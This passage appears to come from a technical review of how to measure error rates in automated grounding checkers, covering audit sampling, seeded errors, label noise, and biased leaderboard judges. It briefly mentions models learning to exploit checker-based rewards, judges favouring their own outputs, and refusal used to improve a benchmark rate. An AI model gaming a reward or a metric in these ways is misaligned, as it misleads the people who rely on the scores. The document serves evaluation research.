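Some recent systems recheck a judge's "supported" verdicts before accepting them. *CoVer* (2026) describes a second call to a language model that receives only the supporting evidence. This call rejects evidence that merely quotes a rumour or headline, concerns a different entity, time or scope, or relates to the claim without stating the fact. It does not recheck claims that the first step refuted.

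The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* combines fixed rules with another model call. If the judge finds passages both for and against the claim, it must report conflicting evidence. If a claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second call checks whether the passages establish who said what, and when. This catches the common case in which a source confirms a fact but not that a particular person said it. If a verdict breaks one of the rules, the program changes it to "not enough information".

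A second check that can only overturn passes cannot increase *f*, but it can reduce *s*. Suppose the first judge has *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20, and the second accepts 95% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. If their errors are independent, together they have *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.06. If the second judge is the same model with a similar prompt, it may accept many of the same unsupported claims, and *f* will fall by less.

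### False alarms

Stricter checks are useful only if they don't reject too many correct claims, and judges already raise many false alarms. Peisakhovsky and colleagues reviewed 100 false alarms from each of their four models. A common mistake was to flag a summary for leaving something out, although the prompt told the models to check only what the summary contained. A judge making this mistake would flag "Northfield's revenue rose 12% in 2024" for not mentioning the $4.8 billion.

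The models also often failed to make simple deductions. A model with this problem would reject "Asia's revenue grew by $260 million" because the figure 260 doesn't appear on the Northfield page. Other false alarms came from harmless changes in wording or from information that the models had missed.

The balance between the two errors varies with the subject. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested their small checker on scientific claims, 41.4% of its errors came from excessive caution, such as rejecting a claim about the "1,000 genomes project" because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. Mistakes over negation and time made up another 32.8%. A prompt that warns against accepting claims because their wording resembles the document's might help with news summaries but lead the checker to reject even more supported claims about scientific papers.

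Checking each fact separately didn't solve the problem for the larger judges. Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared their list prompt with a pipeline modelled on FActScore, using the same models. On average, 66% of the errors the pipeline reported were real, compared with 64% for the list prompt, but the pipeline found only 48% of the real errors, while the list prompt found 57%.

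## Measuring the checker's own errors

People mostly recheck flagged claims, so claims wrongly labeled as supported can go unnoticed. In Zhu and colleagues' study, debugging raised one agent's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8%, but it covered only claims that the scoring program had failed, so it couldn't reveal any that had wrongly passed.

Even someone who does read the passes may find little wrong. Suppose that 10% of claims are unsupported, a share called the unsupported-claim rate, or *u*. The checker passes 40% of the unsupported claims (*f* = 0.40) and 99% of the supported ones (*s* = 0.99). With 1,000 claims, the results are:

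| | Source supports the claim | Source does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker passes | 891 | 40 | 931 |
| Checker flags | 9 | 60 | 69 |

The share of "supported" labels that are wrong is

*uf* / (*uf* + (1 − *u*)*s*) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.891) ≈ 4.3%

The checker passed 40% of the unsupported claims, but only 4.3% of all the claims it passed are unsupported. Someone who reads 20 randomly chosen passed claims has a 42% chance of finding no error. The flags also look accurate, because 60 of the 69 are correct.

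Zhu and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Their scoring program passed 90.6% of all claims on binding, and the analyst who later checked it judged about 4.9% of those passes to be wrong. Wrong passes were therefore 0.049 × 0.906, or 4.4%, of all claims. By the analyst's labels, 12.0% of all claims should have failed, so the program passed 4.4 of every 12.0 bad claims, and *f* is about 37%.

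### Sampling passed and flagged claims

To estimate *f* and *s*, a developer needs an audit set, which is a set of claims with trusted labels. The procedure is:

1. Run the finished checker on claims from the kind of text it will be used on.
2. List the passed and flagged claims separately, and draw a random sample from each list.
3. Have people label the sampled claims against the source without seeing the checker's labels.
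4. Scale the results for each sample up to the size of its list.
5. Calculate *f* and *s* with intervals, both overall and for each kind of claim and source.

In this invented example, a checker has labelled 10,000 claims, and annotators have labelled 600 of them:

| | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the list | 9,310 | 690 |
| Claims in the sample | 400 | 200 |
| Unsupported claims in the sample | 17 | 174 |
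| Estimated unsupported claims in the list | 396 | 600 |

Each passed claim in the sample represents about 23 claims, and each flagged one about 3.5. Scaling the counts by these factors gives an estimate for *f* of 396 / (396 + 600), or 40%. The unscaled counts would give 17 / (17 + 174), or 9%, because flagged claims make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set.

The 95% interval for *f* is roughly 29% to 51%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 17 claims the checker wrongly passed, so most of the labelling effort should go to passed claims.

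Scaling can also lower the estimate of *f* when a sample contains too many passed claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that certifies a number in a research paper if the words around it match those around the same number in the result files. It wrongly certified 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers in their labelled sample, or 13%, but they had deliberately included extra certified numbers. Weighted figures for the papers they held back until the end imply an *f* of about 3%, although this estimate is based on only two wrong certifications.

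Dividing the passed claims into groups can reduce the number that reviewers need to label. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups a model's outputs by the model's reported confidence. The estimate is valid even if the confidence scores are poorly calibrated, as long as reviewers sample randomly within each group and weight the groups by size. Grouping helps when some groups contain more errors than others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds a similar reduction when a language-model judge predicts human ratings well for some types of item and poorly for others.

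A developer could therefore sample more heavily from claims that only just passed the threshold, or from those that a second checker rejected. Every group still needs some labels, because a developer who never samples the claims that passed with the highest scores can't find the mistakes among them.

An overall *f* can hide large differences between kinds of claim. The analyst in Zhu and colleagues' study rejected most of the sampled passes for group holdings. The published figures also imply false support rates of about 12% for Claude, 38% for DeepSeek and 49% for GPT, the three agents tested. These estimates rest on only 5, 10 and 6 wrong passes, so some of the gap may be chance, but a rate measured on one model's text still may not hold for another's.

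### Labelling the claims

Annotators should judge whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* let its annotators consult outside sources because its labels were meant to capture factual correctness. In a grounding audit, labels like these would hide some of the judge's errors, because a true detail missing from the source would be labeled correct, and a judge that passed it from memory would appear to be right.

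Two people should label each claim independently, and a third should settle their disagreements. Raw agreement between the two can be misleading when most claims are supported. If both annotators picked "supported" at random 95% of the time, they would agree on 90.5% of claims. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *The Labeling Problem* reports a kappa of 0.81 on the 300 answers that two people labelled.

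In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, two annotators agreed on 93.8% of 48 claims, with a kappa of 0.89. But when one of them relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, only 75% of the labels matched. Every change was towards "wrong source", so the earlier labels had probably been too lenient. Relabelling a few claims after a break is an easy way to catch such leniency.

### How many claims an audit needs

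If 5% of claims are unsupported, a random sample of 200 claims contains only about 10 that can be used to estimate *f*. If the checker passes 3 of those 10, the estimate is 30%, with an exact 95% interval from 7% to 65%.

The standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, is

√(*f*(1 − *f*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of unsupported claims. With *f* = 0.30 and *n* = 100, it is 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 21% to 39%. Finding those 100 unsupported claims at random would take about 2,000 labels.

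If the checker catches all *n* unsupported claims, its miss rate *f* may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *f* of about 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 claims.

| Unsupported claims | Random claims needed if *u* = 5% | Standard error if *f* = 30% | Upper limit on *f* if none pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 14.5 points | 26% |
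| 50 | 1,000 | 6.5 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 4.6 points | 3.0% |
| 400 | 8,000 | 2.3 points | 0.7% |

*HalluPeer* (2026) tested a detector of false statements in peer reviews of scientific papers. Annotators found such errors in 20 of 1,161 real reviews, and the detector caught all 20. Because that sample is so small, *f* could still be as high as 14% by the same calculation. The detector also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 250.

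These formulas assume independent errors, but claims from the same document often fail together. A checker that misreads a table's heading may get every claim about that table wrong. If each document supplies *m* claims and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* claims carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 10 claims per document and a correlation of 0.1, 100 claims are worth about 53. Many documents with a few claims each therefore make a better audit set than a few documents with many claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues allow for this in their intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single claims.

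### Seeded errors

Unsupported claims are rare, so developers often create them by inserting errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) does this because natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, different between models, and expensive to annotate. Developers also know exactly where each inserted error is.

To run such a test, a developer takes claims that annotators have confirmed as supported and changes one thing in each. After confirming that the source doesn't support the new version, the developer records how many of the altered claims pass. This table shows invented results for a checker tested on 50 altered claims of each kind, with examples based on the Northfield page:

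| Change | Original | Altered claim | Passed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | "Revenue was $4.8 billion" | "Revenue was $4.9 billion" | 4 | 8% | 3–19% |
| Scale | "Americas revenue was $1,140 million" | "Americas revenue was $1,140" | 9 | 18% | 10–31% |
| Unit | "Revenue was $4.8 billion" | "Revenue was €4.8 billion" | 3 | 6% | 2–16% |
| Name | "Northfield Ltd's revenue rose 12%" | "Northfield Energy's revenue rose 12%" | 6 | 12% | 6–24% |
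| Row | "Asia's 2024 revenue was $1,740 million" | "Asia's 2024 revenue was $1,920 million" | 17 | 34% | 22–48% |
| Period | "Asia's 2024 revenue was $1,740 million" | "Asia's 2024 revenue was $1,480 million" | 21 | 42% | 29–56% |
| Negation | "Revenue rose in 2024" | "Revenue did not rise in 2024" | 1 | 2% | 0.4–10% |
| Added cause | "Revenue rose 12%" | "Revenue rose 12% because of Asian demand" | 19 | 38% | 26–52% |

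The developer would learn that this checker needs to match figures to the right rows and periods more reliably, and needs a separate test for claims about causes. Improving how it compares digits would help much less.

The overall pass rate is 80 of 400, or 20%, but this depends on having equal numbers of each kind of error. Suppose 40% of natural errors involve the wrong period, 30% the wrong row, 20% an added cause and 10% a wrong digit. The same pass rates then give an *f* of about 35%.

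The checker should also label the original claims, as the models did in Aarnes and Setty's number tests. Otherwise a checker that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

Changing a claim doesn't always make it unsupported. Replacing "2024" with "2023" in "Europe was the largest region in 2024" leaves the claim supported, because Europe was the largest region in both years. If the developer counts this as a seeded error, they will score the checker's correct pass as a mistake. *FRED* (2025), which uses language models to insert errors into text, describes systematic mistakes in this step as inevitable.

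Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, asked crowdworkers to insert one error of a specified type into news summaries, but 16% of the edits were of a different type. A common mistake was changing a quantity instead of a time, place or duration. The edited summaries were still unfaithful, but without relabelling, the results by error type would have been wrong.

### Seeded and natural errors compared

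Seeded errors can be too easy to catch if the change makes a claim implausible or leaves traces in the wording. Embedding checks easily caught the swapped answers in Sinha's test, described earlier, but failed on realistic errors. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that HaluEval, a popular benchmark with constructed errors, contains strong wording cues that help reveal those errors. A simple measure of how closely an answer's words match the reference answer reached an AUROC of 0.98.

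*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, compares two ways of making false citations. GPT-5.1 caught 85% of those made by altering a real citation but only 66% of those written by a language model, so *f* rose from 0.15 to 0.34. The benchmark also includes about 5 to 20 real-world false citations of each type, too few to show whether the artificial ones are equivalent.

Other seeded errors are harder to detect than natural ones. Automatic metrics had AUROC scores of 0.50 to 0.70 on summaries in which Ma and colleagues' crowdworkers had inserted a single error, compared with 0.70 to 0.84 on existing benchmarks of model-written summaries. The edited summaries differ from correct ones by one small change, while a model-written summary may contain several errors. These metrics date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current judges.

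The effect can also depend on the checker. Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, had a model write answers from a list of arguments. To seed an error, they removed an argument from the list and left the answer unchanged, so the answer now contained an argument that wasn't in its source. They tested the same detectors on these errors and on arguments that the model had added by itself. The scores are AUROC:

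| Errors in the test | Word overlap | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Natural: a whole argument added | 0.840 | 0.953 |
| Seeded | 0.772 | 0.998 |
| Seeded, with the source paraphrased | 0.680 | 0.977 |
| Natural: ambiguous errors, such as a slight change in meaning | 0.814 | 0.851 |

The seeded errors were easier than natural ones for the classifier but harder for word overlap. The classifier had been trained on seeded errors, which probably explains its near-perfect score on them. It did much worse on the ambiguous natural errors, which the seeding method doesn't produce.

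A change that helps a checker catch seeded errors may barely help it catch natural ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker compares each number with slightly altered versions of it, called decoys, and certifies the number only if it fits the evidence better than every decoy. Adding this comparison cut the share of wrong decoy values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%, but the number of natural errors it certified, out of 53, fell only from 8 to 7. Most of the natural errors were real results in the wrong place, while the comparison tests for wrong values that happen to match something in the evidence. It also reduced the share of supported numbers that the checker certified from 60% to 49%.

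Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, treat a detector's score as a joint result of the detector and the benchmark, and classify benchmarks by whether their errors are natural, deliberately provoked or constructed. An audit should likewise report seeded and natural errors separately. Seeded errors can show which kinds of mistake the checker misses, but estimating *f* for real use requires natural errors.

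### Errors in the reference labels

An audit relies on the human labels being right. Even a small share of wrong labels can distort *f*, because supported claims greatly outnumber unsupported ones.

Suppose an audit set has 950 supported claims and 50 unsupported ones. The checker's true rates are *f* = 10% and *s* = 98%. Annotators wrongly label 2% of the supported claims, or 19 claims, as unsupported and make no other mistakes. The checker passes 5 of the 50 truly unsupported claims and, correctly, about 18.6 of the 19 mislabelled ones. The audit counts all of these as false support:

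(5 + 18.6) / (50 + 19) ≈ 34%

The measured *f* is more than three times the true rate, although annotators labelled over 98% of the claims correctly.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for label errors in 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking datasets. Four language models checked every claim against its document. Where at least one model disagreed with the human label, three further judges assessed the model's reasoning. This left 344 claims whose labels a model had disputed with apparently sound reasoning. Two people then reviewed each one:

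| Result of the review | Claims |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 |
| Original label wrong | 117 |
| Model wrong | 68 |

The model was clearly wrong in only a fifth of these cases. Overall, 6.7% of the 1,749 labels were wrong and 9.1% of the claims were ambiguous. The two reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of cases and needed another round to resolve misunderstandings.

Of the ambiguous claims, 38% had incomplete or indirect evidence, and about 30% had wording with more than one reasonable meaning. Another 10% depended on how much rounding to allow, and 20% on outside knowledge. In one example of this, the document mentions "United" and the claim mentions the "Red Devils". A reader who knows that this is a nickname for Manchester United may accept the claim, while another may not.

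MiniCheck ranked second of nine checkers on the original labels but fifth after Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims. OpenAI's o1 moved from third to second. The number of claims labelled unsupported fell by about a fifth, while the number labelled supported rose slightly. So at least some of the "supported" verdicts that counted as errors under the original labels were correct or debatable.

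Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original datasets. They had already filtered out many claims that were unclear without context and balanced the numbers of supported and unsupported claims. They also didn't review every label.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the examples sampled from four datasets. When a group of language models disagreed with a dataset's label, two experts reviewed the example without seeing either label. One dataset had wrongly marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a passage that describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee that year. Correcting such labels raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%.

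Both studies checked labels only where models disagreed with them. This saves work but misses mistakes that annotators and models share. If annotators and the checker both overlook an added cause, the claim keeps its "supported" label and never counts towards *f*. An audit should therefore also recheck a random sample of claims on which annotators and the checker agree.

The same problem makes a result from Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, hard to interpret. They combined six datasets in which people had marked the unsupported words or phrases in a text. A checker based on GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 marked passages, or 25%. Huang and Lane then had GPT-5.4 sort the misses by cause:

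| Cause | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| Error in the human label | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If GPT-5.4 was right, about 1,615 of the missed passages were not errors. Removing them leaves 909 misses among 8,451 passages, so the miss rate falls from 25% to about 11%. But no expert verified GPT-5.4's decisions, and it may accept the same unsupported details as GPT-5-mini, since OpenAI made both models. It would then count some real misses as labeling errors. GPT-5.4 also didn't examine the passages that the checker caught, some of which may have wrong labels too.

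An audit can use a separate "unclear" label for claims on which careful readers still disagree. The developer can then calculate *f* twice, once without the unclear claims and once counting them as unsupported. If the two results differ greatly, the developer needs to refine the definition of support before improving the checker.

### Keeping the audit set separate

A developer who reads the audit results, changes the checker and runs the same audit again will get a lower *f* partly because the changes fit those particular claims. This happens even without deliberate tuning. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, each with a true *f* of 30%, on the same 100 unsupported claims. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will show an *f* of about 21% by luck. Similar prompts make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

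It is safer to use one set of claims for development and another for the audit. All claims from the same document should go into the same set, since otherwise the developer may tune the checker to a table that also appears in the audit. The prompt, threshold, list of aliases and numerical tolerances should be final before the audit starts.

When labels are scarce, cross-validation lets a developer choose a threshold and test it on the same collection. *The Labeling Problem* splits its labelled answers into three parts, chooses the threshold on two and tests it on the third, repeating this until each part has been the test set. It also reports the result for the threshold that works best on the full set, but treats it as an optimistic upper limit.

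Tuning a checker on a very small development set can make it worse. Huang and Lane used a program to tune their checker's prompt with only five examples from each task in each dataset. For GPT-5-mini, the F1 score rose from 0.603 to 0.636 on questions with a source passage but fell from 0.402 to 0.364 on open questions. They suggest that the program overfitted the prompt to these examples.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues kept development and final testing separate. They fixed the main settings of their checker before anyone labelled a claim, and chose two more lenient versions using half of the development labels. They then froze all three versions and drew new papers for the final test. During development they found that the checker was treating each paper's text as evidence for that paper's own numbers, and corrected this before drawing the new papers.

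If an audit reveals a fault like this, the developer should fix it, move the audited claims into the development set, and draw a new sample for the next audit.

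## What wrong labels do to hallucination rates, rankings and studies

A study that uses a grounding check usually publishes the share of claims that the checker flagged and calls it the model's hallucination rate. That share, *r*, includes false alarms and leaves out false support. If *u* is the true unsupported-claim rate, the checker flags 1 − *s* of the supported claims and 1 − *f* of the unsupported ones, so

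*r* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*) + *u*(1 − *f*) = (1 − *s*) + *u*(*s* − *f*)

Solving for the true rate gives

*u* = (*r* − (1 − *s*)) / (*s* − *f*)

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose 10% of a model's claims are unsupported. If a checker labels 99% of the supported claims (*s* = 0.99) and 40% of the unsupported ones (*f* = 0.40) as supported, the measured hallucination rate is 1% + 10% × 0.59 = 6.9%, about a third too low.

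A checker with *s* = 0.95 and the same *f* gives a measured rate of 5% + 10% × 0.55 = 10.5%. This is close to the true 10% only because the errors nearly cancel. In every 1,000 claims, the checker wrongly flags 45 supported ones and misses 40 unsupported ones, so the rate is usable even though 43% of the flags are wrong.

The errors also cancel only near one value of *u*. They balance exactly when

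*u* = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* + *f*)

which is 11.1% for this checker. It would give 6.1% for a model with a true rate of 2%, and 21.5% for a model with a true rate of 30%. Good models look worse than they are and bad models look better. Differences between models shrink by the factor *s* − *f*, here 0.55. If a new training method halves the true rate from 10% to 5%, the measured rate falls only from 10.5% to 7.75%.

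All this assumes that *f* is the same for every model, but *f* depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes. Take two systems that both have *u* = 10% and *s* = 0.99. One invents numbers, which the checker usually catches (*f* = 0.05). The other copies real numbers from the wrong table cells, which the checker usually passes (*f* = 0.80). Their measured rates are 10.4% and 2.9%. About 49% of the second system's claims would have to be unsupported for its measured rate to match the first's.

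The same thing can happen within a single study. If a new prompt makes a model copy numbers from the wrong cells instead of inventing them, the measured hallucination rate falls by 72% even though the model makes as many unsupported claims as before.

### Whole responses

Many benchmarks label whole responses, and a response passes only if every claim in it passes. Suppose each response has ten claims, the checker passes 99% of supported claims (*s* = 0.99) and 40% of unsupported ones (*f* = 0.40), and its errors are independent. A response with one unsupported claim then passes with probability 0.40 × 0.99⁹, or 37%, and a response with two passes with probability 15%. Among responses with errors, those with only one are therefore the most likely to pass. The checker also flags about 10% of responses that have no errors.

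If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, 65% of responses contain at least one unsupported claim, but the checker flags only 51% of responses. The gap between the true and measured rates is 3 percentage points for claims and 14 for responses.

### Measured effects on rates and rankings

Godbole and Jia measured these effects by comparing checkers' rates with human labels, separately for each model that had written the text. One of their datasets, TofuEval-MediaSum, contains summaries of interviews by six models. According to the human labels, between 18.6% and 20.4% of each model's claims were unsupported. Two checkers with almost the same balanced accuracy, 68.5% and 68.8%, gave very different rates:

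| Checker | *s* | *f* | Average rate from the checker | Average rate from human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.96 | 0.59 | 11% | 20% |
| MiniCheck (small RoBERTa version) | 0.75 | 0.37 | 32% | 20% |

The gap was larger for whole summaries. For a model listed as Model-Extra, 49.0% of summaries had at least one unsupported claim, but the measured rate was 19.2% with GPT-4-turbo as the checker and 78.8% with MiniCheck.

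GPT-4-turbo also made Model-Extra look much better than the other five models. It flagged 6.3% of Model-Extra's claims and 11.2% to 12.7% of each of the others', although all six had similar rates under human labels. As a result, its labels showed statistically significant differences in 5 of the 15 pairs of models, while the human labels showed none. If *s* was also 0.96 for Model-Extra, *f* was about 0.83.

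On TofuEval-MeetingBank, a similar set of council meeting summaries, real differences between models disappeared instead. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model had *s* = 0.91 and *f* = 0.36, so the formula predicts that differences will shrink to just over half their true size. The human-labelled rates ran from 11.8% to 22.4%, and the checker's from 16.1% to 21.6%. Human labels showed five significant differences between pairs of models, and the checker found none of them.

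Across eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo got an average of 26% of model pairs wrong, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck got 20% wrong. A checker gets a pair wrong if it finds a significant difference that the human labels don't show, or misses one that they do. Godbole and Jia found no case in which a checker reversed a significant difference, so a large gap between two models in these tests was at least in the right direction. However, most of the models were close in quality, and the datasets had few examples from each.

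Bias can also vary with the size of the model being tested. On recent news summaries from RAGTruth, GPT-4-turbo's labels overestimated the best small model's error rate by 7.3 percentage points, but the best large model's by only 0.8. Comparing models with these labels would exaggerate the benefit of using a larger one.

### Rates that are too high

Automatic checkers don't always make a model look more accurate than it is. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* compares automatic labels with human ones on 900 answers that three small open models gave to general questions. Its false positives are answers wrongly labeled as hallucinated.

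Its human labels record whether an answer is true, not whether the source documents support it. The annotators found hallucinations in 401 answers and none in the other 499. The counts below are totals over the three models.

| Automatic labeller | Correct answers flagged | Hallucinated answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, asked about support | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, asked about factual correctness | 76 | 47 |
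| Claude Opus 4.7, asked about support | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, asked about factual correctness | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B, asked about factual correctness | 26 | 260 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 63 | 195 |

GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of correct answers when its prompt asked about support, so a benchmark using those labels would greatly overstate how often models get facts wrong. Many of these flags would be right in a grounding check, though, because a true detail missing from the source is unsupported. When the researchers removed the extra details from the answers, the false alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The two Claude rows are much closer together, which suggests that Claude was already judging truth when the prompt asked about support.

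Word overlap instead underestimated hallucination rates and reversed the ranking of the three models. Annotators found hallucinations in 38% of Gemma's answers, 45% of Llama's and 51% of Mistral's. The rates from word overlap were 31%, 30% and 28%, respectively. The study used a separate threshold for each model, and a single threshold might give a different ranking.

### How current leaderboards check claims

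*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of Google benchmarks that includes FACTS Grounding, in which models answer requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge whether the document supports the whole response, and a model's score is the average of the two judges' acceptance rates. Responses that dodge the request count as failures, since a model could otherwise score well with short, vague answers.

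Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 responses with human labels. Their precision and recall imply these counts:

| Judge | Supported responses accepted | Unsupported responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 (*s* = 0.83) | 35 of 68 (*f* = 0.51) |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 (*s* = 0.73) | 22 of 68 (*f* = 0.32) |

People accepted 79% of these responses, and the judges accepted 70% on average. The overall score was therefore too low, even though one judge accepted half of the unsupported responses and the other accepted a third.

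If these rates held for every model, a model with perfect grounding would score 78%, and one with an unsupported claim in every response would score 42%. A true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 3.6 points. But the rates probably don't hold for every model, because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini score 36% and 29%, below the 42% minimum. Disqualified answers could explain some of this, but in the benchmark's first version, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), disqualifying them lowered scores by only 1% to 5%.

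Most published scores have a margin of error of about 2 points, far smaller than the uncertainty about the judges. The test had only 68 unsupported responses, so the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash's *f* extends about 12 points either way.

The models used as judges are also ranked on the leaderboard. In the first version, models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than other models' outputs, though not every judge rates its own outputs highest. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), two other judges ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first, with the fewest hallucinated responses. Gemini ranked o3-mini-high first, counting 29 hallucinated responses from that model and 31 of its own.

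Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, runs a leaderboard of models based on their summaries of more than 7,700 articles. Its own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts the whole summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. The hallucination rate leaves out articles that a model refuses to summarise, so a model could improve its rate by refusing the hard ones. Vectara publishes the share of articles each model answered, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95%.

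Vectara's announcement of the current version gives no figures for how often HHEM agrees with people. The lowest rate at launch was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The detector therefore raised few false alarms on this model's summaries, but the low rate puts no useful limit on *f*. With no false alarms, the true rate would be 6.6% if *f* were 0.50 and 16.5% if *f* were 0.80. Vectara researchers have also built FaithJudge, a language-model judge that uses examples of hallucinations marked by people. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives the limitations of existing detectors as the reason for building it.

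*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks individual claims in conversations about law, research and medicine. Models must cite a source for each factual claim. A judge looks for the source, opens the full text where possible, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text. It then decides separately whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either test. For programming questions, another judge labels the whole response.

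Two annotators checked more than 120 claims from ten responses about research. The judge's decisions matched their consensus 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on its content. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions.

The agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge's errors were false alarms or false support. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had a measured content failure rate of 29.5%. If the judge was also wrong about 12.1% of these claims, the true rate could be anywhere from 17.4%, if every error was a false alarm, to 41.6%, if every error was false support. GPT-5.2 with web search had a measured rate of 51.6%, and the same calculation gives a range of 39.5% to 63.7%, which overlaps slightly with Claude's.

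The judge's error rates may also differ between these two models. Fan and colleagues report that Claude cites more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often finds research papers. A claim may be easier to confirm from a short encyclopedia article than from a long PDF.

### Support and use of the source

A support rate also can't show whether the model used the source. A model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from memory, then cite a retrieved page that confirms it. The page supports the answer, so even a perfect grounding check would pass it.

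Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document supports the claim and influenced the model to make it. This differs from the common use of "faithful" to mean "supported by the source".

They tested Command-R+, a model trained to answer with citations:

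1. The model answered a question from five retrieved documents. For example, it named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in "Rocky" and cited two of them.
2. The researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of another document, such as one about a 1974 speech by Richard Nixon.
3. The model answered again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited that document for the same statement.

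The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document was random, 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the document for something else. These figures exclude the roughly one third of cases in which the model no longer made the same statement.

The test shows that the model sometimes picks citations by matching words. The researchers planted the matching words, so the 57% figure doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test also covers only one model.

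Another approach is to compare how much a model hallucinates with and without the evidence. *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, by Gonehal, Wen and Novey, compared models' summaries of 119 lung cancer cases under identical prompts, changing only the evidence. The index is the proportion by which a model's hallucination rate falls when it gets the evidence. A model whose rate fell from 80% without evidence to 20% with it would have an index of 0.75.

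With evidence, the four models had support rates from 81.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 93.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), but their index values ranged from 0.336 to 0.984. Without evidence, Gemini 3 Flash made unsupported claims in 91.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64.8%. Gonehal and colleagues report that the index reverses the safety ranking that the support rates give.

A high index doesn't mean a model's summaries are safe, however. A model that invents many claims without evidence has more of them to drop when it gets evidence, and a doctor reading the summaries written with evidence would still find more unsupported claims in Gemini 3 Flash's. A low index can mean that a model repeated what it learned in training or, as with GPT-5.4-mini, that it tended to refuse when it had no evidence. To tell these cases apart, Gonehal and colleagues also measured how similar each model's summaries with and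 without evidence were. The index also depends on a language-model judge, which can distort it by wrongly labelling claims as supported.

### Checkers that select training data

Developers can also use a checker to filter training data or to reward a model. Suppose 5% of the claims in a dataset contain invented numbers (*f* = 0.05) and another 5% contain numbers from the wrong cell (*f* = 0.80). With *s* = 0.99, filtering cuts the share of unsupported claims from 10% to 4.6%, but wrong-cell errors make up 94% of the unsupported claims that remain. The errors in a model's training data would then be mostly ones that the checker misses, and the same checker would give that model a good score.

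A reward based on an automatic checker has a similar weakness, since a claim with a number from the wrong table cell would get the same reward as a correct one 80% of the time. The padding described earlier shows that models learn to exploit such scores. Measuring the result with a different checker and with human labels is therefore safer.

Wrong labels also affect research on the checkers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces a benchmark with three extra sets of deliberately noisy labels and reports that label noise makes detectors perform worse.

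### Correcting the rate

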